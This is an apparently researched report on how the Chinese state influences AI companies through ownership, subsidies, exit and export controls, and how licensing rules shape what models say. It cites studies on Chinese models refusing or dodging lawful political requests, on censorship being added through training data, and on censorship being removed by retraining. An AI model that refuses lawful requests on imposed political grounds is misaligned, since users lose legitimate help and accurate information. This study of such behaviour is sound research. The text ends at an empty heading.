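A Party committee's powers depend on who owns the company. In state-owned companies, the committee has a leading role under the Party constitution and discusses and decides major questions. In private companies, its job is to carry out Party policy, guide and supervise the company in obeying the law, and lead bodies such as the trade union. A Party secretary at a private AI developer can organise study sessions, tell managers what the Party leadership expects and report to the Party outside the company, but the post does not carry a vote on the board. The distinction matters less if the secretary is also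 a senior executive.

Few founders of AI companies seem to be Party members. WireScreen identifies seven members among the 52 leading figures in Chinese AI that the magazine The Wire China listed in February 2025. The seven are officials, laboratory directors and one chief executive, though some memberships may not be public. Founders more often have ties to the state through its political assemblies. Cheng and Lim say that Pony Ma of Tencent, Robin Li of Baidu and Liu Qiangdong of the retailer JD.com have held seats in China's legislature or its main advisory body.

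The number of Party branches would be a poor measure of control. Almost any large Chinese company will have the three Party members needed to form a branch, and a branch that mostly arranges lectures counts the same as one whose secretary the chief executive consults before each product launch. Minutes showing that a Party committee had changed a management decision would be much better evidence, but companies have no reason to publish them.

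### Subsidies and government contracts

Local governments provide most of the funding. Shenzhen offers up to 500 million yuan a year (about $69 million) for research and the training of AI models, and up to 200 million more to help people use them. Guizhou province attracted data centres from Tencent and Alibaba Cloud with cheap electricity and land. In return, cities want companies to set up there and work on national priorities.

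Cities can also let companies operate before national rules or approvals are in place. In 2022 Wuhan let Baidu run driverless taxis on public roads, although China had no national law on liability for accidents. By 2024 Baidu had more than 400 of them there. That year one hit a pedestrian, and people began asking harder questions about safety and insurance. Meituan, a delivery company, began commercial drone trials in Shenzhen in 2021, about two years before the national aviation authority approved the service.

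These arrangements also give companies leverage. Officials win promotion partly by showing that their city is growing and modernising, so a mayor may need a famous AI company more than the company needs the mayor. If one city asks for too much, another will probably make an offer. But companies still work hard to keep local officials friendly. In a study that Cheng and Lim cite, Hanming Fang and colleagues found, from 6,541 yearly observations of Chinese companies between 2007 and 2018, that companies spent more on entertainment and donations when local leaders changed. Presumably they did this because a new leader could harm them.

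Subsidies matter least to the richest companies. DeepSeek raised more than 156 billion yuan in its two funding rounds, and Shenzhen's entire annual budget for model research and training would be about 0.3% of that. Subsidies matter much more to a small robotics company with one municipal backer.

The state can set strict terms as a customer. Huawei's 2024 contract to provide cloud services to the Sichuan provincial government, which Cheng and Lim read, makes all the data government property. When the contract ends, Huawei must return the data and destroy every copy or pay a penalty of 30% of the contract's value. If Huawei fails to report a major security incident promptly, it must refund everything it has received and pay a further 20%, and in serious cases the police and state security may investigate. A police contract with the facial recognition company Yitu has similar rules about returning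 data.

Much of this contract would be normal in a government contract anywhere. It binds Huawei on one job and gives Sichuan no say over the rest of the company. The state's influence comes from companies wanting the next contract. A company that earns most of its revenue from government can't easily risk displeasing it, while one with millions of paying users can decline to bid.

### The National Intelligence Law

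China's 2017 National Intelligence Law requires companies to assist intelligence work, including private companies in which the state has no investment. Under Article 28, people who obstruct the intelligence agencies can be detained for up to fifteen days, or prosecuted if the obstruction is a crime. The obvious requests to an AI company would be for users' conversations, access to its computers, or help from its engineers.

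Legal experts disagree about how far the duty extends. Under the law, cooperation must be "in accordance with law", and in 2018 lawyers for Huawei told American regulators that Chinese law did not let the government force the company to plant spying tools in its equipment. Donald Clarke, an American scholar of Chinese law, replied that the wording matters much less than whether anyone can hold the security agencies to it. His objection seems right, especially since the law's secrecy clause stops a company from seeking outside support.

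The law works best for obtaining things a company already has, and an agency can only ask for what it knows exists. It is poorly suited to deciding which products a company develops. Open weights also limit what the state can obtain. If a hospital in Brazil downloads a Chinese model and runs it on its own computers, the developer never receives the patients' questions and so can't hand them over. The developer could be made to hand them over if the hospital used its online service instead.

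The duty covers every organisation in China, so it can't explain why some companies are more compliant than others. It applied equally to Moonshot, which was 18.1% government-owned, and DeepSeek, which was 0.28% government-owned in August.

### Whether companies comply because they depend on the state

Curtis Milhaupt and Wentong Zheng argued in *Beyond Ownership* (2015) that large Chinese companies behave similarly whether they are private or state-owned. Both kinds prosper by staying close to officials, who control subsidies and access to markets, and both carry out government policy. Only five of the founders or controllers of the hundred largest private companies had no formal ties to the Party or the state. On this view, the state's influence over a company depends less on how many shares it owns than on how much the company would lose if officials turned against it.

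Cheng and Lim, drawing on Milhaupt and Zheng, agree that ownership is a poor guide to state influence, but they see more of a bargain between the state and companies. They describe the state as an investor that leaves managers to run their companies, a regulator that rewards compliance, and a buyer that keeps to written contracts. They call this approach collaborative and "not necessarily autocratic". Companies also influence the rules. Robin Li, whose company Baidu makes self-driving cars, used his seat on the advisory body in 2022 to ask for policies that would speed up their commercial use. Pony Ma has submitted more than fifty proposals to the legislature, and SenseTime, a facial recognition company, helps to write national AI standards.

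Most of this evidence fits both views. Li's seat let him lobby but also gave him something to lose. Cheng and Lim write that companies fall into line through "internalized awareness of political expectations", which sounds more like caution after what happened to Jack Ma than like a bargain. The government picked their fifteen companies as partners, so the companies were likely to look cooperative. None of the five start-ups that WireScreen traced is among them. Cheng and Lim acknowledge that public documents can't reveal every form of state influence.

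The two views predict different outcomes if a developer refuses a city's request to build a model for local government. If Cheng and Lim are right, the developer should lose the subsidy and little else. If Milhaupt and Zheng are right, an unrelated bank loan might fall through or an unrelated licence might take another year. Researchers could also study cities that cut their subsidies for budgetary reasons. Companies that had been complying for the money should then follow official priorities less closely, while those that comply out of dependence should continue as before. Comparing companies with similar state shareholdings but different sources of income would also help.

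DeepSeek set its own terms for investors, and some state investors accepted them while at least one walked away. This is a small point in favour of the bargain. But the investors' requests were commercial ones about the terms of an investment, and a company that can refuse China Mobile's investment arm may not be able to refuse the Ministry of State Security.

State ownership of DeepSeek has jumped to nearly 5%, but it will be hard to isolate the effect on the company's behaviour because its dependence on the state is changing at the same time. 刘 reports that DeepSeek is expected to apply by the end of 2026 to list on Shanghai's STAR Market, which requires the securities regulator's consent. Citic Securities, which is preparing the listing, is also one of the new state-backed investors. If DeepSeek becomes more cautious over the next year, the cause could be its new shareholders, its listing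 application or both.

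## How Beijing controls AI staff, takeovers and exports

A company that can leave a country has some leverage over its government even if it never goes, because officials who think a demand would drive away its jobs, taxes and technology have a reason to ask for less. Singh and Reuel list the threat of moving abroad as one way a company can weaken a state. The threat doesn't depend on courts, newspapers or elections, so it can still work where the government controls all three. Being able to leave also protects individuals, because an engineer who could take a job in Singapore can more easily refuse an order at home.

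An AI company can leave China in several ways: its engineers can emigrate, a foreign buyer can acquire it, or it can transfer its models and code to a company abroad. The Chinese authorities tightened their control over all of these during 2026. Companies can still move between Chinese cities, but that gives them leverage only over mayors.

### The Manus case

Manus is an AI agent, a program that independently carries out tasks such as browsing the internet and writing reports. Butterfly Effect, a start-up with offices in Beijing and Wuhan, launched it in March 2025. That summer the start-up became a Singapore company and laid off staff in China, according to *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026). It also moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore, according to *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (荣, 2026), an article in the Chinese magazine Nanfengchuang.

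Meta bought Manus on 29 December 2025. Caixin's *China Orders Reversal of Meta's $2 Billion Manus Deal* (2026) puts the price at about $2 billion, while 荣 puts it at $2 billion to $2.5 billion. After the sale was complete, a commerce ministry spokesperson said on 8 January 2026 that several departments would assess whether it complied with Chinese laws on export controls, technology transfer and overseas investment.

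Manus had not built a large general-purpose model of its own, so it wasn't obvious that it had exported anything China restricted. Caixin consulted lawyers about this. According to a digest on Caixin's page, labelled as AI-generated, one lawyer thought that Manus's methods for planning tasks and operating other software might match items on China's existing list of restricted technologies. If so, moving the code to Singapore could have counted as an export.

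During the review, the authorities reportedly barred Manus's founders from leaving China. The company had moved to Singapore, but the authorities could still stop its founders from leaving while they were in China.

The order to undo the deal came on 27 April, from a different agency and on a different legal basis. An office of the National Development and Reform Commission, China's planning agency, prohibited the purchase. The office reviews foreign investment for security risks, so in effect Beijing treated an American company's purchase of a Singapore company as a foreign investment in China. Meta maintained that the deal "complied fully with applicable law", as *Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal* (2026) reports, but it obeyed the order.

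Undoing the deal took months. Meta barred Manus and its staff from its internal data systems from the start of June, according to The Business Times' *Meta starts unwinding Singapore-based Manus deal by splitting operations, data* (2026). Stan's *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal* (2026) reports that the founders were trying to raise $1 billion to buy the company back. On 11 August Manus told users that it was becoming independent again and would delete some of the data they had generated since the purchase. By early September the original founding team was running it as an independent company, according to TechNode's *Manus resumes independent operations after Meta deal collapses* (2026).

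Beijing reversed Meta's takeover of Manus, but it could not recover whatever Meta's engineers had learned from Manus in the five months before the systems were separated. A government that wants to keep technology at home therefore has a good reason to intervene before a sale closes.

荣 relays a criticism from a research institute at Fudan University in Shanghai, which called Manus's approach "bathing", meaning that a company washes off its Chinese origins before going abroad. In the institute's view, Manus developed its technology in China, set up a shell company in Singapore and sold the package to a large American company. The criticism is fair about where the technology came from, but "shell" doesn't fit well, because Manus had moved its headquarters and core staff.

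In early June, the government then issued new rules on overseas deals that involve Chinese investors, technology, data or national security, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026). The rules took effect on 1 July. The same article, a Reuters report, cites three unnamed people who said the authorities also investigated other AI start-ups that had moved abroad, to see whether they had broken export control laws.

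The Manus order also affects founders who have no plans to move. Start-up founders and investors commonly cash out by selling to a large American company. If Beijing may undo such a sale, the main alternative is to list the company's shares, which in mainland China requires a regulator's consent. The order therefore makes founders more dependent on officials for permission to list.

### Travel approvals and exit bans

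China has long restricted foreign travel by executives of state-owned companies, researchers in sensitive fields and some leading academics. In 2026 it extended these controls to private AI companies. Some top AI staff at Alibaba and DeepSeek have needed official approval to travel abroad since earlier in the year, according to *怕都跑去美國？* (2026), the Taiwanese news site Newtalk's summary of Bloomberg reporting.

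Bloomberg, citing unnamed sources, reported at the end of September that the controls now extended to the spouses and children of certain AI and semiconductor executives, who must get approval even for short trips. It also reported that officials had explained the wider restrictions to the people affected, including founders of well-known start-ups, and planned to add more people over time. The measures are reportedly not a blanket ban, and it is unclear whether they apply to the families of everyone under restriction.

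Including families would close an obvious gap. An engineer allowed to attend a conference abroad has a strong reason to return if the rest of the family is still in China, but might stay abroad if they have already left.

The public rules are narrower. In July, the State Council, China's cabinet, released regulations on exit and entry that took effect on 15 September. According to Newtalk, the authorities can stop citizens from leaving if those citizens break rules on export controls or technology trade and their conduct may endanger China's industrial or technological security. People who engage in illegal activities abroad can face a ban of six months to three years from the date they return, according to *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026), an AFP report in The New Indian Express.

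These regulations apply to people the authorities accuse of wrongdoing, while the approval system that Bloomberg describes applies to people because of their expertise. The evidence for the exit bans is much stronger than the evidence for the approval system, which would affect far more engineers in ordinary times.

Even the published rules leave officials a lot of discretion. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist at the National University of Singapore, told AFP that security and criminal activities "can be vaguely defined and easily adjusted", and that outsiders will learn how China uses the rules only from actual cases. Dylan Loh of Nanyang Technological University thought the restrictions "send a message" that China will act against leaks in sensitive areas. The rules could send that message even if the authorities rarely enforced them.

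Travel approvals could also make it harder for a company to refuse the state on other matters. An official can delay a travel request for weeks without giving a reason, which is less drastic and attracts less attention than arresting a well-known founder. A manager with customers in Dubai or a daughter at university in London would want to stay on good terms with that official, even when the official was asking for something unrelated to travel. The system would make this kind of pressure easy, though none of these reports describes officials using approvals in this way.

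### What the draft export list covers

Officials discussed tougher export limits before publishing any. The Straits Times reported on 8 July that the commerce ministry had spent the previous month meeting technology companies, including Alibaba, ByteDance (the owner of TikTok) and Zhipu (known abroad as Z.ai). They discussed restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models, closed and open, including models not yet released.

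Three unnamed people described the meetings. Only one of them reported the harshest ideas, saying officials talked about making leaks of AI technology an offence under national security law and restricting who could fund AI start-ups. Two of the three said the scope was still under discussion and that limits might apply only to future models.

Chinese legal experts had already proposed a tiered system at a meeting in May. Companies would only need to file basic open-source tools with the authorities, while more advanced ones would need a security review. The most sensitive frontier models could not be released to the public, or could be used only within China. The proposal was not government policy, but it received some official attention when a journal of the Supreme People's Court published a summary.

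On 16 October the commerce and science ministries published a draft revision of China's list of technologies whose export is banned or requires a licence. It would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI and the rest in biomedicine and solar power. The draft would ban exports of the most sensitive technologies. According to 荣, these include models trained on what Chinese law calls "core data", and high-performance agents built mainly for defence, critical infrastructure or core government work. The ban would also cover technology for generating malicious software with AI.

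Other technologies would need a licence if they passed certain thresholds. The table shows some of the thresholds that 荣 reports. In each row for models or agents, a technology has to meet all the conditions unless the row says "or".

| Technology | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Large models | At least 10^26 computing operations in training, or at least 2 trillion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), or a place in the world's top ten |
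| Agents that plan | Splits a task into at least 20 steps, with 80% accuracy in the splitting and 90% success on the steps |
| Groups of agents | At least 60 work at once, take no more than twice as long as one agent, and reach 85% consistency |
| Agents that use tools | Handles at least 200 outside tools, picks the right one 90% of the time, and succeeds 90% of the time when combining three or more |
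| Computing clusters | More than 10,000 accelerator chips |

The agent thresholds settle much of the doubt about whether Manus has restricted technology, because a company can have such technology without building its own large model if its agent plans well enough.

The top-ten rule for models is harder to apply. A company can count its model's parameters before release, but the model's rank depends on what rivals release and who does the ranking. An unchanged model could therefore need a licence in March but not in June.

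The draft would not cover much of what Chinese companies do abroad. In published answers to reporters, the commerce ministry said the controls would apply when restricted technology moves from China to another country. A bank in Jakarta could therefore keep using a restricted Chinese model through a website, an app or an API (a connection that lets one program use another over the internet). Installing the model on the bank's own servers would count as an export. The Chinese developer could get an automatic licence to run the model on its own cloud servers in Indonesia.

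Technology that is already public, through open-source releases or academic papers, is exempt. The exemption matters a great deal because many of China's best models have open weights. 荣 gives several examples. Moonshot's Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 all have more than 2 trillion parameters, but only ERNIE 5.0 is fully closed and therefore not exempt. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, which is below the threshold, but its top-ten ranking would have made it subject to the controls if DeepSeek had not already published the weights.

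Developers would still need a licence before publishing the weights of a new restricted model, though approval would be automatic. The ministry promises near-immediate approval for open-source releases, and also for Chinese companies that build their own data centres abroad, have chips made in foreign factories or do joint research with foreign partners. Officials have the most control before release, because nobody can recall weights once people have downloaded them. If officials later decided to stop a release, they would only need to stop approving licences automatically.

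The October draft is milder than the ideas reported in July. It does not restrict online access, and it favours open releases. The ministry says it consulted major companies and considered their suggestions beforehand, so the companies may have talked officials out of stricter limits. Or officials may never have been serious about the harshest ideas, which came from a single source. If the companies did win concessions, they can still bargain with Beijing over rules that affect their sales, even as leaving becomes harder.

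### Registration before the final list

The new controls affected companies before the list was final. A notice from 商务部 (2026), the commerce ministry, required them to register exports of the listed technologies from the day it appeared, including exports already under way. They must name the recipient and the country, describe the technology and its intended use, and estimate the price.

Registration applies when a company transfers ownership of a listed technology abroad, licenses it for use there, or comes under the control of a foreign owner. The ministry can add other cases. The rule on foreign owners matters most to start-ups because it covers the sale of a whole company, not just its patents or code. China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology Amid US Trade Truce* (2026) cites trade lawyer Ting Peng as saying the requirements could affect cross-border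 investments and corporate deals.

Companies have to judge for themselves whether their technology is on the list. If they judge wrongly and break technology export rules, the September regulations let the authorities stop the people responsible from leaving the country.

On 22 October, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that the registration covered releasing models openly and licensing them for use overseas. Both companies' models were already available abroad, so registering did not open a new market to them.

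If the account is right, the two companies completed the process within six days, which suggests that it is not onerous. But the account covers only two successes, and the people behind it have a reason to reassure foreign customers. If a company's registration had stalled, neither the company nor state media would be likely to report it.

Public comment on the draft closed on 15 November. No final list seems to have appeared by early December, so the thresholds could still change and temporary registration remains in force.

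Beijing could now intervene much earlier in a case like that of Manus, with several chances to stop the sale before any money changed hands. In 2025 Manus moved its core staff to Singapore, and the public learned of an official review only after Meta had bought the company. A similar start-up today might need travel approval for its leading engineers. If its agent met one of the thresholds, the start-up would have to register before transferring the code to a Singapore company, and again before selling itself to a foreign owner. The rules on overseas deals could also apply.

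### Beijing's reasons and the case against the controls

The commerce ministry presents the draft list as a routine update that is not aimed at any country. It says other major economies control similar technologies, and Washington had indeed used export controls on Anthropic's most advanced models in June. The ministry also says it wants to prevent misuse and keep AI under human control. Its example is software that writes and alters malicious code, which criminals could use against power grids or government systems.

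Some of this concern is probably sincere. Two of the unnamed people in The Straits Times said Chinese officials were deeply worried about Mythos, an Anthropic model that is good at finding weaknesses in software, and feared Washington might use it against China.

But preventing misuse explains the list's ban on exporting technology for malicious software much better than its limits on large models in general. Anyone can download an open model and remove its safeguards, yet open releases get automatic licences, while selling a closed model's technology to one foreign company, even an ordinary bank, may need a full review. These rules make more sense if the aim is to keep China's most valuable technology under Chinese ownership while letting Chinese products spread. 荣, who supports the controls, describes them similarly, as a new stage in which "technological sovereignty" comes first.

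There is a reasonable case for that aim. Governments in many countries block foreign takeovers of companies they consider strategic, and public money helped fund much of China's AI industry. Losing a leading start-up to a foreign buyer can mean losing its future products and the engineers it would have trained.

Critics reply that exit controls may cause people to leave sooner. Newtalk relays Bloomberg's analysis that the travel restrictions could have a chilling effect on China's technology industry. Some engineers may have to decide early in their careers whether to work in a sensitive field in China or move abroad while they still can.

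The same reasoning applies to founders. Someone who registers a company in Singapore before writing any code has no Chinese technology to export, and someone who isn't yet well known is unlikely to need travel approval. Manus's founders waited until they had a successful product, and other founders may conclude that this was too late. The penalties for conduct abroad could also discourage engineers from returning, if they fear they won't be allowed to leave again.

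A young founder who leaves China early gives up Chinese customers, local subsidies and a large supply of engineers, and has to find investors and a visa elsewhere. Many founders will stay, especially if they expect the controls to affect only a few hundred people at the top. Beijing may also be willing to lose some unknown engineers if it keeps the ones who have already built something valuable.

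It is too early to know who is right. The exit regulations have been in force for less than three months, and Newtalk notes that there is no evidence that the Manus case led directly to the travel restrictions. Researchers could compare the share of new AI start-ups with Chinese founders that register abroad from the beginning with the share before 2026. They would need to allow for changes in foreign visa rules and start-up funding, which also affect where people go.

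Even if the critics are right, early departures would be a poor substitute for the check that companies have lost. An unknown graduate who moves to Singapore cannot make officials reconsider a demand, because officials do not know what they are losing. DeepSeek or Moonshot could make them reconsider by threatening to leave, but such companies now find it hardest to leave. Departures might restrain Beijing if there were enough of them to damage the industry visibly, but that would take years and would not help a company facing a demand now.

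## How licensing and censorship shape what Chinese models say

AI companies that stay in China have to follow its rules on what a chatbot may tell the public, chiefly the 2023 Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services. Article 4 prohibits content that incites people to overturn the socialist system, harms the country's image, or undermines national unity and social stability. These phrases are too vague to guide engineers much, so the authorities have published a technical standard that turns them into tests with pass marks.

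### From training data to public launch

The standard, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (Standardization Administration of China, 2025), took effect on 1 November 2025 and lists 31 risks in five groups. The first group covers eight violations of "socialist core values", including subversion, separatism and harm to the national image, but also terrorism and pornography. Nine more risks are forms of discrimination, five are commercial violations such as copyright infringement, and seven are harms to individuals such as defamation. The last two, inaccurate and unhelpful answers, matter mainly in sensitive fields such as medicine. Most of the list would look familiar to a European regulator, and political censorship falls almost entirely within the first group.

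A developer must first test a sample from each data source, such as a website or public dataset, and reject the source if more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", which mainly means presenting any of the first 29 risks. The developer then filters the data it has collected. The table shows the checks that follow.

| What assessors check | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items for each type of data, such as text or images | 96% acceptable |
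| Training data, by software | 10% of all the data | 98% acceptable |
| The model's answers, by hand and again by software | 1,000 questions, from a bank of at least 2,000 | 90% free of all 31 risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300, from a bank of at least 500 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300, from a bank of at least 500 | At most 5% refused |

The 96% threshold applies to training data, not to the chatbot's answers, and it leaves room for a lot of forbidden material. Even the stricter software test allows 2% of the data to be forbidden, which would be 20 million documents in a collection of a billion. A model can therefore learn about the Tiananmen Square protests from its data, and the developer then has to stop it from discussing them.

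An early draft of the 2023 Measures would have required all training data to follow the government's information controls. According to The Star's *Move fast, but obey the rules*, a New York Times article from early 2026, the final version covers only output that the public can see. The draft would have set companies back by months, because early Chinese models were built on foreign models trained on sites such as Reddit and Wikipedia.

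A developer can't pass both refusal tests by making its model refuse everything about China, because the questions that the model should answer include some about China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs". The model has to answer many of these questions in an acceptable way. This may be one reason why Chinese models often recite an official position instead of declining to answer.

The 90% test applies to the model's output before filtering. Developers therefore have a strong reason to build restrictions into the model, where they can remain when it is used abroad. The standard also calls for filters around the service. Developers must keep a list of at least 10,000 forbidden keywords, update it weekly, and screen what users type. They must also suspend service to people who keep entering forbidden material and employ staff to monitor the output.

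The developer files the service with the Cyberspace Administration of China before launch. Article 17 of the Measures requires a security assessment and an algorithm filing for any service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) describes this as government approval before release, so filing works much like a licence. Regulators approved 238 generative AI services in 2024. By November 2025 the total was 611 services and 306 apps, according to CEIAS, a Central European research institute that studies Asia.

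The standard gets most of its force from the filing requirement. It is formally a recommendation, but its drafters wrote it to support filing, and a company that ignored it would have to satisfy the regulator some other way. Its English translators at Georgetown University doubt that officials can enforce its stricter parts, because Chinese companies compete fiercely and release new models quickly.

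### Labels and enforcement after launch

Since September 2025, developers have also had to label what their models produce. Tech Jacks Solutions' *TC260 National AI Standards* (2026) lists the labelling standard as the only mandatory one among four that took effect in 2025. The standard requires visible labels and metadata, which is information stored inside the file. Readers can see from the label that a machine wrote a text, and officials could use the metadata to trace it, but neither shows what the model left out.

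Regulators keep checking services after launch. Pan and Xu cite a Carnegie Endowment report that special teams from the Cyberspace Administration audited models, focusing strongly on their answers to politically sensitive questions. From April to July 2025 the agency ran a campaign against the misuse of AI. It later reported that the developer Baichuan had stopped using questionable data sources, and that other companies, including 360, had become better at blocking political and pornographic content. These are the regulator's own claims of success, but they show that it targets both the data companies use and how they filter content.

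When Zhipu applied to list its shares in Hong Kong, it warned investors that regulators might not always find it compliant, and that this could have significant legal and financial consequences. Most companies facing that risk would block too much and annoy some users rather than block too little and risk losing their service.

### How Chinese and foreign models answer the same questions

Three groups of researchers have compared how Chinese and foreign models handle political questions.

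Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, in Chinese and in English. They chose topics that censors had removed from social media, that Human Rights Watch had reported on, or whose Wikipedia pages China had blocked. They asked nearly every model each question 100 times, in separate conversations.

In Chinese, Baichuan's model refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek's 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and Zhipu's ChatGLM 10%. None of the five American models refused more than 2.8% of the time. Pan and Xu also counted answers that missed the key facts entirely. DeepSeek had the highest rate of these, at about 22%, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models they scored. Baichuan and ChatGLM, at about 8%, were within the American range. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear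 weapons technology.

Weaker technology or differences between Chinese and English text could explain some of the gap in refusal rates between Chinese and American models. But on 30 less sensitive questions, the Chinese models refused much less often and the gap shrank. Switching to English also lowered refusal rates, but by much less than the gap between Chinese and American models.

ChatGLM was the only Chinese model in the study that predated the 2023 Measures, and it refused least. This fits the idea that the rules cause the refusals, but ChatGLM is a single model, and it also came out of a university. Pan and Xu say they have not proved that regulation is the cause. Most of their models date from 2023, and they wrote the questions in June of that year.

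In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested newer models with 216 requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, such as organising a petition. The requests came in sets of three, with one version set in China, one in a foreign democracy and one in an invented place. Within each set, only the city names and the word for the government differed.

When asked in English, the four Chinese models refused 86% of the requests set in China, 24% of those set in a foreign democracy and 29% of those set in an invented place. A generally cautious model would have refused all three at similar rates. The four American models refused 23% of the requests set in China and almost none of the others. Perhaps the American models treat activism in China as dangerous for the person asking.

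The Chinese models also refused 60% of requests to organise other people, compared with 33% of requests to express an opinion. They refused 54% of organising requests that supported the government. This matches earlier research on Chinese social media, which found that censors tolerate much criticism but suppress posts that could mobilise people. The models are less selective than those censors, since they also refused 42% of requests that only criticised the government.

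Liu and colleagues think this broad refusal deprives the rulers of information, because they learn about grievances and failed policies from criticism. That may be true of criticism that people never publish. But the company still has the user's question, and a private question to a chatbot may be more candid than a public post.

Counting only outright refusals can understate how often models avoid political requests in Chinese. When Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment in Chinese, the gap in refusal rates between requests set in China and those set abroad was much smaller than in English. But the models dodged 23% of the political requests without refusing outright, for instance by pointing users to official channels, compared with 2% in English.

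The same researchers checked whether Chinese models are stricter only on politics. They compared 58 political requests with 58 harmful but non-political ones of similar severity. The gap in refusals between Chinese and American models was 18 percentage points wider on the political requests, but with only eight models this could easily be chance. This extra gap disappeared when they left out two of the American models. The better evidence for political control is that the same model changes its answer when a request names Beijing instead of Washington.

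*InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and colleagues, 2026) tested models current in July 2026. It asked each one, in English, to write social media posts supporting 50 neutral facts and 50 well-founded claims critical of China, such as that its military violently suppressed the 1989 protests. The table gives the share of requests in which the model made the claim without weakening it.

| Model | Developer | Neutral facts | Claims critical of China |
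|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | DeepSeek | 96% | 18% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | 96% | 41% |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | 88% | 24% |
| GLM 5.2 | Zhipu | 99% | 92% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 95% | 77% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | Google | 98% | 90% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 70% | 83% |

Zhipu's model, GLM, behaved much like Google's, although Zhipu is subject to the same Chinese rules as DeepSeek. The rules evidently leave developers some freedom over what they offer foreign users in English. GLM may be stricter in Chinese, which the experiment didn't test.

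### Where political control enters a model

A developer or the state can influence a model's political answers through its initial training data, the later training that teaches it how to respond, or the filters on the finished service.

Training data can affect what models say without any instruction from the government. For *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public training dataset with about 189 million Chinese documents. They found that 3.1 million of these, or 1.64%, shared long passages with articles that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. That is about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%, depending on the keyword. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known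 government or news sites, so blocking those sites would not remove most of them.

To test whether such text changes a model, Waight and colleagues further trained Llama 2, a Meta model originally trained on little Chinese text. After training on 6,400 government-scripted articles, almost 80% of its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's. After 64,000, it answered that China was not an autocracy, whereas a version trained on the same number of ordinary Chinese web pages answered that it was.

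American models show signs of the same influence. Nine research assistants compared pairs of answers that GPT-3.5 had given to the same question in Chinese and in English. On questions about China, they judged the Chinese answer more favourable to the government 75% of the time. On other subjects the figure was about 50%, the rate expected by chance. Across 37 other countries, commercial models also tended to give more favourable answers about a government in its own language where the press was less free.

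The Llama experiment shows that state media has an effect beyond that of ordinary Chinese text, which might be friendlier to China for reasons unrelated to the state. Waight and colleagues accept that none of their studies is decisive alone. Fortune (2026) notes that there is no evidence of Beijing deliberately manipulating American models. Beijing wouldn't need to do so to influence them, because state media is free and plentiful and developers collect it along with everything else.

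Developers shape the model more deliberately in later training, by showing it examples of good answers or rewarding the answers they prefer. Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *R1dacted*, found that a developer needs very few examples to add censorship at this stage. They added 30 censored answers about Taiwan to a set of 1,000 training examples meant to improve a model's reasoning. The resulting model censored its answers to 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan, while its scores in mathematics and science hardly fell. It also began censoring answers on sensitive topics that the 30 examples had not mentioned.

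Filters are separate programs that check a model's input or output. They are easiest to detect when the same model behaves differently depending on how people reach it. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) reports that Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 refused 20 questions about company reports when the researchers used Moonshot's own connection, but answered all 20 when they went through an intermediary. In the experiment by Quelle and colleagues, Moonshot's filter blocked 55 of the 200 requests critical of China.

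Filters can also block harmless questions. Eight of the 20 refused questions concerned the state-owned distiller Kweichow Moutai, whose annual report quotes a speech by Xi Jinping, but six were about Nintendo, whose report contains nothing politically sensitive. Three DeepSeek models also refused five of the Moutai questions, so Chinese censorship could affect even an investor checking the distiller's accounts.

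### What remains after a download

Someone who downloads a model's open weights and runs them abroad is no longer subject to the developer's filters. The training data and later training still affect what the model says, because they shaped the weights.

DeepSeek's R1 is the best-studied case. Naseh and colleagues collected 10,030 questions that R1 censored but that three American models treated as harmless. R1 gave a stock answer favourable to China to 97% of these questions and refused 3% outright. It also skipped the step-by-step reasoning that it normally writes before an answer. On a separate set of 2,880 questions, spread evenly over 96 sensitive topics, R1 censored every question on 66 of them. It censored questions even when people ran copies of it on their own computers.

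The censorship was weaker in some other languages. When the researchers translated the questions, R1 censored nearly all of them in Chinese, 81% in Korean and 61% in Farsi.

R1's censorship almost disappeared from the smaller models that DeepSeek derived from it. DeepSeek made these through distillation, training existing Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 examples. On the same 10,030 questions, each of the six smaller models censored 0.3% or less. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites this research as showing that R1's censorship passes to models distilled from it, but the figures suggest the opposite. The Taiwan experiment shows only that censorship can pass to a distilled model if the training examples include it.

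Developers can also remove censorship on purpose. The American company Perplexity retrained R1 with 40,000 prompts on about 300 censored topics and released the result as R1-1776. Naseh and colleagues gave it their 10,030 questions and found no refusals or stock answers. Other developers have edited or deleted the parameters most closely associated with censorship. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) concludes that R1's censorship can be removed, but not easily.

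Removing a model's censorship doesn't necessarily make its answers accurate. Naseh and colleagues also got the original R1 to answer the censored questions and compared its answers with those of the retrained R1-1776. GPT-4.1, acting as judge, rated the original more accurate 58% of the time. In one answer, R1-1776 wrongly described the dissident Qin Yongmin as a student leader in the 1989 protests. Retraining can stop a model from refusing to answer without teaching it facts it never learned or removing a slant it picked up from state media.

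### Whether worldwide use spreads censorship

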